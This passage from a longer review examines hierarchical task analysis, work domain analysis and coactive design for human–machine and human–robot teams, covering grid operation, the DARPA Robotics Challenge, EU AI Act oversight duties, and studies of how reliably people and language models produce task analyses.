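Koster followed a senior operator at TenneT through an overload that the forecast had missed. When the load on one line reached 110%, the operator began to prepare a backup plan. At 120%, alarms sounded. The operator tested two switching options in a simulator, but neither solved the problem. Redispatch would take too long, and forcing a producer to shut down seemed too risky.

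The operator then found a solution outside the standard sequence, which was to isolate a section of the grid. A simulation showed that this would remove the overload but leave the area without its N-1 reserve. The operator accepted the risk, had a colleague arrange the switching, and ordered redispatch from two producers as a lasting solution. The operator found the cause only after taking these steps. A facility that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

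An HTA of the standard response might look like this:

- 0\. Line loading within limits
  - 1\. Overload detected and compared with the forecast
  - 2\. Effective switching option found and carried out
  - 3\. Production reduced by redispatch
  - 4\. Production reduced by a forced shutdown
  - 5\. Loading confirmed within limits

The plan is to do 1, then 2, then 5. If no switching option works, the operator goes to 3, or to 4 if there is no time for 3. The next table shows how this hierarchy and the work domain analysis could each help during the event.

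| Moment | Task hierarchy | Work domain analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast shows no overload | A reminder to compare it with the actual load | A comparison of declared and actual production in the area |
| Both switching options fail | The next remedy to try | Other equipment that affects the same line |
| Redispatch is too slow and a shutdown too risky | No further branch | The connection between line loading and the N-1 reserve, which suggests giving up one to protect the other |
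| The section is isolated | A reminder that redispatch is still to be done | The purpose that remains at risk until the reserve returns |

The work domain analysis is most useful in the third row, where the task hierarchy has no more branches. It shows that the reserve and the loading limit both serve reliable supply, and which equipment affects them. The operator still has to think of isolating the section and test that solution, with little time to search a model of 193 concepts. A display based on the analysis would have to highlight the relevant part.

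The task hierarchy is better for tracking unfinished work. Isolation was only a temporary solution, and an operator who stopped there would have left the area exposed to the next failure. Only the HTA includes steps for arranging redispatch and checking that the overload has gone.

This event is a fairly mild test of the objection to HTA. The overload was unexpected, but Koster lists a temporary loss of redundancy among the operators' usual remedies, so a more thorough HTA would probably have included isolation. Koster also observed that much of the operator's reasoning followed established procedure. The operator was not using either analysis, so the case cannot show how much either would have helped.

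A work domain analysis does not cover everything either, because it contains only the constraints that the analysts know about. A model built on the assumption that declared production was accurate would have hidden the cause of this overload. The analysis can also leave out the people who run the system, so *Integrating operator function in work domain analysis of electric grid operations* adds the operators' role.

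### The case for using both

Work domain analysis is normally the first phase of a broader framework, cognitive work analysis. Later phases examine tasks, possible strategies, the division of work and the skills people need. Üreten, Olatoye and colleagues (2021), for example, studied both the work environment of grid operators and their control tasks in *Exploring Electric Transmission Operation with Cognitive Work Analysis Models*. Cognitive work analysis therefore differs from HTA mainly in starting with what the system makes possible, rather than with a goal and how people reach it.

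Salmon, Jenkins, Stanton and Walker compared the two approaches in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (2010). They found differences in theory, method and contribution to design, but concluded that the approaches complement each other. An HTA can specify a known task in enough detail to design a display or procedure for it, while a cognitive work analysis leaves more room for untried ways of working.

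The case for combining the two analyses is even stronger when the operator supervises AI. A work domain analysis alone gives the operator no task to delegate, because it describes conditions of the grid, such as "the grid can survive any single failure". But it does identify limits that the operator can set or relax. In the TenneT event, an operator with suitable software could have asked it to find a switching plan that removed the overload, and allowed it to give up the N-1 reserve in one area until redispatch took effect. In that instruction, the task and the condition for ending it come from an HTA, and the limit comes from a work domain analysis. GridOptions cannot take such an instruction, but its measures of loading and complexity already describe plans partly in terms of limits.

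A display can also combine analysis of the system with analysis of the task. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) used an abstraction hierarchy to help fighter pilots compare plans for a group of drones. The display always shows the top three levels, which range from the expected success of the mission to factors such as timing and risk to each group of aircraft. Pilots can open the lower levels, and a separate view shows when each drone will do each task. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the design with fighter pilots. Mussi and colleagues recommend a similar combination for critical infrastructure, in which an analysis of constraints determines what a display shows and an analysis of activities determines when it is shown.

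### When the machine has its own hierarchy

Some AI systems for grids also divide the problem into levels. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the highest score. This is slow when there are thousands of possible switching actions. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits each decision into stages, so the program searches fewer options at each stage.

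Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, divided control into three levels. The top level determines whether to act, the middle level selects a substation, and the bottom level selects a configuration for it. They tested several versions on a small standard network, all with a fixed rule at the top level. The version that used learning at both lower levels did best on the hardest task.

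The program's three levels exist to shorten the search, although they look like a task hierarchy. In the TenneT event, the operator thought about an overloaded line, a backup and the time redispatch would take. A supervisor could tell the program to use a different substation, but "protect this line until redispatch takes effect" does not correspond to any of its levels. Hoc's objection to Playbook applies here too, because the person and the machine may divide the same problem differently. The mismatch could be greater if a program learns its own subgoals, since these may not have names that an operator would recognise.

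Mussi and colleagues are more optimistic. They imagine a system that tells an operator to reduce the load in one region by 20% and explains how local generators and rerouting will achieve it. The operator would understand this advice, but only because the system's designers chose levels that operators already use. A division made for speed can also suit people. For example, the algorithm of Groeneveld and colleagues groups consecutive hours with the same configuration into blocks, which makes the calculation manageable and also suits operators, who want to know when they will have to switch.

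Recent results mostly concern how well the programs perform. CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET had built hierarchical learning agents for grids and railways by September 2025 and that hierarchical methods had made large networks easier to handle, but it gives no scores for them. It also says that a program trained to imitate good decisions outperformed standard reinforcement learning. On the congested day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, their exact method found plans without overloads, while an evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated variation and selection, found none. A hierarchy of learned decisions may therefore not be necessary for day-ahead planning on a grid of this size. It could matter more in real-time operation, which leaves no time to calculate thousands of loadings first.

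A program without any hierarchy can also leave control with the operator. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) searches ahead through possible switching actions and ranks the best. The operator tests them in a simulation and makes the final choice.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

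- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. It is less clear whether this includes a planning tool that leaves every action to people. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GridOptions still needed a full risk assessment.

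These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

Article 14 does not prescribe an HTA or any other division of tasks. A provider could try to comply by supplying clear displays, training and a stop button, and leaving the operator to monitor outputs. This may not be effective oversight, given the out-of-the-loop problem. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far people can oversee such systems in practice. A task hierarchy could help a provider show where a person can intervene and what information they would have, while a work domain analysis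 could show which limits that person needs to watch.

The article also concerns one person controlling an AI system, while most control rooms rely on several people. The senior operator at TenneT needed a colleague to arrange the switching and two producers to reduce their output before the grid was secure again. A list of who does which task would not show how much these people depended on one another, and designers of human–robot teams face the same problem.

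## Human–robot teams: dependencies between tasks given to different agents

Suppose a robot has to open a valve in a damaged building while an operator watches through its cameras from a safe distance. An HTA would list the operations, such as walking to the valve, gripping the wheel and turning it, and a designer could assign each one to the robot or the operator. But the robot may need the operator to point out the valve, and the operator can do this only if the robot's cameras are facing it. A list of assignments would not include these dependencies.

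In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) see this as a general weakness of supervisory control. Dividing a task among agents treats the parts as separable, but much of the difficulty of working together arises because one agent's work depends on what another is doing, often at the same moment. They cite the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who remarked that coordination problems vanish if one takes task assignments literally.

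In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made a similar case against scales of automation. Sheridan's ten levels originally described a single decision, but later researchers applied them to whole activities. Automating one step can also change the steps around it. Suppose a computer lists some options and waits for a person to ask it to choose. If a designer removes the wait, the computer moves up the scale, but the scale doesn't show that the person can no longer see the options or decide when the computer chooses.

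### What agents need from one another

Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard from soft dependence. A robot that must enter a room with one door has a hard dependence on that door. If there are two doors, its dependence on each is soft. Soft dependence also covers help that an agent could manage without, such as a warning or a message that a colleague is running late. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependence, but this is an impression from their own work.

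Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer needs other help to avoid obstacles, but now has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, the automatic controller in the resin plant would give the operator the new task of checking it.

Coactive design is a method for finding such needs and building a system that meets them. It has three requirements:

- **Observability** means that agents can see the relevant parts of each other's state, and of what each knows about the task and surroundings.
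- **Predictability** means that agents act consistently enough for others to plan around them.
- **Directability** means that agents can influence what others do, through commands, advice or warnings.

A robot that Terrence Fong built for a 2001 thesis met the requirements of observability, predictability and directability. It could drive around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When unsure, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer and asked a yes-or-no question. The operator could observe the obstacle, predict that the robot would ask, and direct it by answering. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so its dependence on the operator was soft.

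All three requirements apply to both the operator and the robot, since a robot may also need to know what the operator is doing. Johnson and colleagues do not recommend maximising any of them, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### The interdependence analysis table

The method's main tool is a table that grows out of an HTA. The analyst:

1. enters the task hierarchy in the left-hand columns;
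2. lists the capacities each operation needs, such as knowledge, skills, senses or energy;
3. adds a set of columns for each possible division of roles, with one agent performing the operation and the others supporting;
4. colours each cell to show how well that agent could perform or support;
5. looks for patterns of colour that reveal a need or an opportunity for help;
6. works out what the agents must observe, predict and direct for the help to work.

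The colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For the valve, part of the table might look like this. The operations and ratings are invented.

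| Operation | Capacity needed | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valve identified | Recognising it in the camera picture | Orange | Orange | Green | Red |
| 2. Robot within reach | Keeping its balance while walking | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| 3. Hand on the wheel | Positioning the hand | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 4. Valve fully open | Judging how far the wheel has turned | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |

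The robot cannot identify the valve alone. If the designer wants the robot to perform operation 1 with help, the operator must be able to see the camera image and mark the valve in it, and must know that the robot will wait for the mark before walking. The operator cannot help the robot balance because the operator's signals would arrive too late, so the engineers must make the walking software reliable without help.

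Either agent could position the hand, but neither is reliable. If each succeeded 80% of the time and their failures were independent, letting the second agent try when the first failed would raise the success rate to 96% (1 − 0.2²). The gain would be smaller if a common cause, such as poor lighting, made both fail. For the last operation, the operator can judge the wheel from the picture, but a reading of how far the robot's arm has turned would save time.

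After building each form of support, the designer goes through the table again, because any change may alter what the agents need from one another.

### Blocks World for Teams

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when an agent gains autonomy without any such support. In their computer game, Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software agent collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. The partners could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent made no mistakes in its own work, but it reported only that it had finished a task.

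Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent did on one command |
|---|---|
| 1 | A single action, such as going to a room or picking up a block |
| 2 | A short sequence, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Found a block of a given colour, choosing where to search, or delivered one |
| 4 | The whole task, including the choice of blocks |

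As the agent's autonomy rose, participants found it less demanding to work with and gave it fewer commands. They also found it more opaque, meaning they knew less about what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were statistically significant.

The effect on performance is less clear. Average completion times were shortest in the middle of the scale, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). The researchers also point out that 83% of participants were not fastest in condition 4. This is weak evidence, because about 75% would not have been fastest in that condition even if all four had been equally fast.

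The errors are more informative than the completion times. In condition 4, both partners often carried a block of the same colour when the team needed only one, which rarely happened in the other conditions. The agent also blocked the person's way into a room far more often. Participants lost ten blocks, five in condition 4 and three in condition 1, where giving so many commands may have distracted them. Duplicated work added perhaps 30 seconds, while completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, which may be why the errors had no visible effect on the times.

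Most participants (63%) said the team in condition 3 had performed best, while 17% chose condition 4. One described the agent in condition 3 as "automatic, but still have control". The person still held the overall plan and delegated parts of it, much as a Playbook operator does.

Johnson and colleagues deliberately left nearly all communication out of the experiment, so it does not show that autonomy itself causes coordination problems. A message such as "I have the red block" might have prevented most of the duplication, but no condition included one. People send such messages when they can. In an earlier pilot study, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe in *Coactive Design*, 12 people played the game in all-human teams and could talk freely. About 60% of their communication concerned their progress or what they had seen in the rooms. Progress reports became more common as the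 order of the blocks became more complex.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a much harder test in a competition for robots that could help after disasters. In the first round, 26 teams from eight countries controlled a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. It had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap and open the valve. DARPA delayed signals by at least half a second and limited data traffic to encourage autonomous solutions. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which included several of Johnson's colleagues, used coactive design and accepted the drawbacks of extra communication. It won with 52 of 60 points, ahead of a team with 39.

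Johnson and colleagues describe how the table shaped their work on the hose. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not write software to do it. Instead, the operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used it to plan its steps. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen, and the operator dragged it back. The operator also moved a virtual arm that turned red if the real arm could not reach the chosen position. The operator used this tool for 99% of arm commands, but the team would have failed three of its five hose runs if the operator had not also been able to control individual joints.

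The team's attempt to automate picking up the hose shows that letting an operator approve each step may not be enough. The engineers first recorded a successful sequence of actions and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. They then let the operator watch and approve each step, but an operator who saw a mistake could only abandon the sequence and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

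During the five hose runs, the team used 50 of these scripts. Half ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts nine times per run on average to check them, and corrected their actions seven times. Eight scripts failed, but the operator recovered from every failure. A supervisor who could only accept or reject the next action could not have made those corrections.

The later two rounds used a real robot, and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) reports that the institute's team placed second in both. In the 2015 final, the robot fell twice on the first day but completed all eight tasks on the second, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. According to The Robot Report, only three of the 23 teams completed all eight.

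These results show that a team could build a very good system with coactive design, but not how much the method contributed. The institute also had strong walking software, and its operators practised several times a day in the final weeks. Kim, Knoedler and colleagues describe a rival team whose software detected possible failures, stopped the robot and let a remote operator step in. That team scored 14 of 16 points over the two days without a fall, while the institute's robot scored 15 with two falls.

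### When two functions need the same thing

The institute's robot had also fallen in the second round, after turning a valve. To reach the valve it had to squat, which pushed its knees to their strength limit, and the team knew the right knee was weak. The operators forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked away, and the knee collapsed. The robot could turn valves and walk well enough separately, but both tasks relied on the same knee.

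Any set of narrow automated functions can fail like this, including the primitives proposed for railway dispatchers. In an invented example, one function holds a departing train for passengers changing from a late one, and another finds a platform for each diverted train. A dispatcher, who could easily understand either function, runs both at 14:05.

Train P is due to leave platform 4 at 14:10. The first function holds it for passengers on train Q, which should reach platform 5 at 14:15. The second function uses the timetable, which shows platform 4 free from 14:10, and sends diverted train R there for 14:12. P is still at the platform when R arrives, so R stops outside the station. Q then comes up behind R on the same track.

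| Train | Is waiting for |
|---|---|
| P | Passengers on Q |
| Q | R to clear the track |
| R | P to leave platform 4 |

No train will move until somebody breaks the deadlock, for instance by sending P away without its passengers. With only the first function running, P would have left a few minutes late, and with only the second, P would have left on time and R would have taken its place. An analyst could still rate both functions highly for combinability, because the conflict is over a platform and a stretch of track that appear in neither function's name. An analyst using Annett's check for overlapping operations would also miss the conflict, since holding trains and assigning platforms are different tasks.

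In their earlier paper, Johnson and colleagues reduce the common kinds of dependency to two, and both occur here. R needs platform 4, which is a resource dependency, and R can enter only after P has left, which is a temporal one. They add that every dependency creates a need for monitoring. The second function should therefore have checked whether P had left, or the first should have reported that it was holding P.

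Testing functions one at a time will not reveal such conflicts, and testing them together soon becomes laborious. Fifteen functions form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. Listing the tracks, platforms and staff that each function uses would narrow the search to functions that share at least one of these.

### An extension of task analysis

Johnson and colleagues keep HTA as the starting point of their table. They credit it with useful insight into how tasks depend on each other, but object to treating the division of those tasks among agents as a complete design. The hierarchy supplies the rows that an analyst rates, and the extra columns show what a designer must provide so that the agents can work on those tasks together.

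The hierarchy's plans also specify the order of operations, which the columns do not. Each cell covers one agent and one operation, so the cells for turning the valve and walking could both have been green even though the robot fell. An HTA plan could have prevented the fall by specifying the sequence "turn the valve > stand up > walk". For the final, the team gave a second operator a checklist based on mistakes made in practice, which served much the same purpose.

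The table grows quickly as agents join the team. If every agent can perform each operation with support from all the others, the table needs four columns of ratings for two agents, nine for three and 100 for ten. Analysts can reduce the number of columns by grouping agents into roles, but may then miss differences between agents in the same role. The ratings also go out of date whenever an engineer improves the robot.

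After the competition, the institute's engineers built longer behaviours, such as picking up balls, from simple ones, such as walking to a place and grasping. They also added the kind of support that coactive design recommends. The robot shows the operator its next planned action, and an operator who sees a badly placed footstep can pause the behaviour, move the step and let the robot continue. This approach closely resembles the orchestration of primitives, although the institute achieved these results only in a laboratory under ideal conditions.

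### Role-play and task analysis for a pharmacy robot

Some robots need to work with people who have never used one. *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (Wingren, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a robot that advises pharmacy customers about emergency contraceptive pills. Privacy rules made it hard to film real customers, so the researchers set up a pharmacy in their laboratory. Two pharmacists each served three people playing customers, and the researchers filmed the conversations and interviewed the customers afterwards.

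One researcher then wrote an HTA from the recordings, and another, a pharmacist, helped refine it. Each goal became a state in the robot's software. For example, the robot greets the customer and then moves to the state in which it finds out what the customer needs. The hierarchy also helped the team identify where a pharmacist should take over from the robot.

Role-play can capture skills that pharmacists use but cannot describe, which an interview might miss. It may also make the work look tidier than it is, because pharmacists in a laboratory have no queue and know they are being filmed. The study describes a design process and does not test whether the resulting robot served customers better.

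Wingren and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Johnson's. They found HTA very practical for turning a conversation into software, but poorly suited to several actors who work in parallel and respond to each other. Plans can express some of this, but they soon become cluttered. The problem would grow if the analysis also had to cover how the robot coordinates its own components, such as a language model and software that recognises people's actions. Other methods handle such interaction better, but Wingren and colleagues found them harder to turn into a working robot.

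They also mention that, even for hammering in a nail, it is not obvious why an analyst should choose two subgoals instead of three. This difficulty affects every use of HTA in this field, including the rows of an interdependence table. Another researcher watching the same six conversations might have produced a different hierarchy, and the robot would then have behaved differently.

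## How reliably people and language models carry out the analysis

An interface built on a task hierarchy can offer the operator only what the analyst included in the hierarchy, so the analysis needs to be reliable and valid. It is reliable if two analysts, or one analyst on two occasions, produce the same hierarchy. It is valid if the hierarchy suits its purpose, and ultimately if acting on it improves performance. An analysis can be reliable without being valid. For example, two analysts who copied the official infusion procedure would produce identical hierarchies, but both would leave out the drugs that nurses give before a doctor prescribes them.

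### What professional analysts leave out

Ainsworth and Marshall published a survey of professional task analyses in 1998. Annett counts 30 studies from the defence industry in the survey and says that only half specified a stop rule and a third used no diagrams. Only a minority reported their recommendations and how these followed from the analysis. Ainsworth and Marshall thought the analysts with the most human factors experience had produced the most insightful work.

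Huddlestone and Stanton say the same survey covered about 90 studies from the defence and nuclear industries. Half of the military reports included an HTA, but only a minority contained plans. Most of the nuclear analyses had plans, and those without them seemed to describe simple sequences.

These gaps matter more when the hierarchy is the basis for supervising a machine. A hierarchy without plans doesn't show the operator or the software when an operation should start. If the stop rule isn't stated, a reader can't tell whether a branch ends because the risk is low or because the analyst ran out of time. The survey is old, though, and it mainly assessed written reports, so some analysts may have applied a stop rule without mentioning it.

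People unfamiliar with HTA also said they sometimes misread the diagrams. Huddlestone and Stanton think the standard notation contributes to this, because readers have to remember a plan written in numbers while they look for the matching operations. One diagram of an aircraft taxiing needs twelve underlines to show that a single subgoal continues elsewhere. An operator reading such a diagram on a control room screen would have the same difficulty and less time to work it out.

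### Experiments with students

Stanton and Stevenage (1998) gave nine engineering students up to four hours of training and practice in 11 common methods, including HTA. A week later, the students used each method to evaluate a car radio cassette player and rated the methods on qualities such as consistency and usefulness. HTA took the longest, both in measured time and in the students' opinion. The students preferred observation and interviews to the more structured methods. Stanton and Young separately surveyed professional ergonomists. Few replied, and those who did agreed that HTA was useful but needed more training and practice than most methods.

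Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000) taught a small group of students to divide operations, define them by their objectives, apply the p × c rule, and draw up diagrams and tables. Each student then analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea, and the researchers scored the quality of the analyses on 13 criteria. The students did poorly, especially at constructing a hierarchy. In a second study, students from the same population received better training and produced better analyses of the same tasks, but problems remained.

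Huddlestone and Stanton report that many students who analysed the task of making tea drew something closer to a flowchart than a hierarchy. Most did not write formal plans, though some may have forgotten to. The students also had trouble deciding where the task began and ended and when to stop dividing it. Most presumably knew how to make tea, so the difficulty probably lay in the method. Adams and colleagues similarly found in 2013 that novices typically wrote one plan for the top level and none below it.

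Beginners with a few hours of training are a poor guide to experts' performance, but the missing plans also appear in the survey of professionals, which suggests that experience does not always fix the problem. None of these results measures reliability directly. A score on 13 criteria shows how well one analysis follows the method, so two students with different hierarchies could both score highly.

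### Does acting on the analysis help?

Annett thinks reliability depends mainly on the analyst's skill in comparing sources and resolving disagreements between the people who do the work. On validity, Annett admits that tests of the recommendations are "rarely, if ever, reported". Annett's best evidence is that specialists had kept using HTA for more than 30 years. This shows that they find it helpful but doesn't establish its validity, since time-and-motion study had been in use for half a century when HTA's developers judged it inadequate for complex work.

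Some methods built on HTA have better evidence. Task analysis for error identification (TAFEI) combines an HTA of what a person does with diagrams of a device's possible states to find ways of reaching an unwanted state. In *Validating Task Analysis for Error Identification*, Stanton and Baber (2005) report that TAFEI predicted errors better than less structured methods did. It also reached acceptable levels of test-retest reliability (the consistency of repeated analyses) and concurrent validity (agreement with another measure of the same thing). These findings support using an HTA to predict errors, but they do not establish that two analysts would write the same HTA.

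Studies of human–machine teams often assume a task hierarchy without testing it. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes the benefits of a hierarchy that people and software agents share, but leaves the method of dividing the task to other work, including Annett's. Fern and colleagues compared three plays with other kinds of control, but not with plays based on a different analysis. Researchers could test the analysis itself by having separate analysts study the same job, building an interface from each hierarchy, and comparing how well operators perform with them.

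### Two hierarchies of one task

*Learning to Delegate and Act with DELEGACT* (Verstappen, Cardinaels and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of hierarchy matters. It describes a prototype that divides factory assembly work between a person and a robot arm. If tightening bolts needs more precision than the robot has but is tedious for the person, the system can split the task so that the person aligns each bolt and tightens it lightly, and the robot finishes tightening it.

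Suppose two analysts study how a cover is fastened with eight bolts, in a factory that gives the robot every operation that does not require precise alignment. The times below are invented.

| Analyst | Operation | Needs precise alignment? | Time for eight bolts | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2. Bolts fitted and tight | Yes | 160 s | Person |
| B | 2. Bolts aligned and started | Yes | 40 s | Person |
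| B | 3. Bolts fully tightened | No | 120 s | Robot |

Both hierarchies are defensible. Neither has gaps or overlaps, and Analyst A could reasonably stop at operation 2 if loose bolts were rare and cheap to fix. But the person does all the work under A's analysis and a quarter of it under B's. B's version also gives the person a natural point to inspect the bolts before telling the robot to continue, but it adds a handover. Someone tightening a crooked bolt by hand may feel that something is wrong, while the robot would need another way to detect it.

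Verstappen and colleagues make the second kind of hierarchy more likely by instructing a language model to keep dividing a step if its description contains several actions, or if either the person or the robot could plausibly do it. In effect, this is a stop rule for allocating work. It reveals more tasks the robot could take over, but each extra division can create another dependency between the person and the robot.

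The stopping point has similar effects when people share work. For *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three trained researchers used an HTA to describe how nurses in Kenya feed sick babies through a tube. They stopped dividing the task when they agreed that the description was detailed enough, then used the lowest-level tasks for further analysis, including who could share the work. If one of those tasks combined a simple action with a risky one, this approach could not assign them separately. Because the researchers produced a single hierarchy by consensus, the study did not measure how much three separate analyses would have differed.

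### What language models get wrong

A language model can draft a hierarchy in minutes, which helps because the method is slow by hand, but the results are not automatically consistent. In *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025), a model extracts goals from interviews about planned software and arranges them in a hierarchy. Because its output varies, the researchers run the extraction ten times. The model also adds some goals that the interviewee never mentioned, to group similar ones. An analyst might do the same, but would then check the draft with the interviewee. Agreement between the ten runs can't replace that check, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

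Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, a model well behind current ones, on human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. They used a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that includes a task analysis. Without documents about a particular plant, the model invented two versions of an accident in which a steam generator tube bursts. It then analysed how the operators might fail, and two experts in the method reviewed the result.

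The accident descriptions were technically coherent and included realistic procedures and alarms. However, two of the pressure settings might have come from different plant designs. The experts found more serious faults in the analysis:

- It left out the required account of events, the timeline and the task analysis, and went straight to a list of possible failures.
- It divided the work too finely. The experts would normally treat cooling the reactor system and lowering its pressure as one action, because operators alternate between them and each affects the other. They considered two further items to be part of that action too, which would reduce the model's list from six failures to three.
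- It mixed in terms from other methods and used labels that do not exist in this one.
- It drew conclusions about the "dominant failure modes" without doing the calculations needed to identify them.

This is one analysis by one model, and the experts commented on it but did not score it or compare it with a person's analysis. Newer models may follow the method better, especially if given its instructions. The second fault is the most relevant to HTA because an operator working from the model's list would see cooling and pressure reduction as separate tasks and might delegate one without the other.

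Other evidence is consistent with this but less specific. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two safety analyses unaided, one using FRAM and the other using STPA, a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

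Language models also affect the information that goes into an analysis. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025), a review, describes a study of interviews about transport work. AI-led interviews took 10 minutes instead of 35, but the resulting models of the experts' knowledge lacked 20–30% of the categories that human interviewers had found. On average, 19–32% of the AI-generated content was material the expert had never mentioned. The review's citations have gaps, so these figures suggest a risk but are not reliable estimates of its size.

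Verstappen and colleagues avoid the interview by giving GPT-5 a video of a skilled worker explaining the assembly while doing it. The steps therefore come from an actual assembly, but a recording of one successful attempt doesn't show what to do if a part is damaged or a tool is missing, unless the worker mentions it. The researchers tried the system on a virtual reality headset and an air compressor, but did not measure how accurate its task lists were. For the compressor, it proposed changing the robot's tools without allowing for the time needed to do so by hand.

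### Omissions in a fluent draft

Hildebrandt (2026) argues in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* that polished writing can hide a judgement with no evidence behind it. Missing steps are even harder to see, because the reviewer has nothing on the page to question. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. Experienced operators should do better, but they may also overlook a missing step that they would carry out without thinking in their own work.

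Comparing the draft with a separate human analysis reveals gaps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) makes this comparison for plans to complete tasks on websites. A language model labels each step as aligned, partial, missing, decomposed or unmatched. It also assesses whether extra detail is useful or harmful. Detail can be harmful if, for example, it relies on a button that the agent has not yet seen. The same labels could apply to an invented draft for the railway closure.

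| Expert's operation | Model's draft | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Location and length of closure known | Confirm where and how long the track is closed | Aligned |
| Affected trains identified | Look up train routes; mark those that cross the closure | Decomposed |
| Best rerouting strategy selected | List possible diversions | Partial |
| Changes passed to signal setters | Send changes to signal setters | Aligned |
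| Signal setters' acceptance confirmed | – | Missing |

The draft in the middle column has no step for checking whether the signal setters have accepted the changes. The procedure looks sensible without one, so the omission is noticeable only in the comparison. If a partial match counts as half, the draft covers 3.5 of the five operations, or 70%.

That score is hard to interpret because there is a lack of good data on how closely experts' HTAs agree. If a second expert, working alone, would match only four of the first expert's operations, the model is 10 percentage points behind a human analyst rather than 30. Some of the differences between the model's analysis and the expert's may also be defensible, like those between the two analyses of the bolts.

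A score for the operations alone would also miss errors in the plans. Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues built a human-annotated dataset of tasks, such as planning a wedding, that records both the steps and which steps must come before others. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates the form of a business process diagram separately from its meaning. The same separation would be useful for HTA, because a draft with perfect numbering can still describe the wrong work.

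Plans need particular attention because people rarely work straight through a list. *LawFlow* (2025) compared how people and language models carried out the same expert-written plan for the legal work of forming a business. People returned to earlier subtasks 17.5 times on average and carried out only about half of the steps. The models carried out about 80% of the steps, each of them once. An analyst who studied a model instead of watching lawyers would probably write a fixed sequence and miss the conditions under which people go back or can skip a step.

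As a remedy, Hildebrandt proposes that the model work in small steps and record the evidence for each claim. For a critical task, the record would include who acts, the cue, the action, any coordination and the timing. The model must stop and ask for any necessary source that is missing, and each result must pass a review before it is added to the accepted analysis. Like the railway researchers' indicators for primitives, the task record does not cover feedback, although the larger event that includes the task has a criterion for success.

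Hildebrandt illustrates this scheme with an example but does not measure whether it reduces errors. Hildebrandt suggests testing this by deliberately removing part of a procedure and checking whether the model reports the gap or fills it with something plausible.
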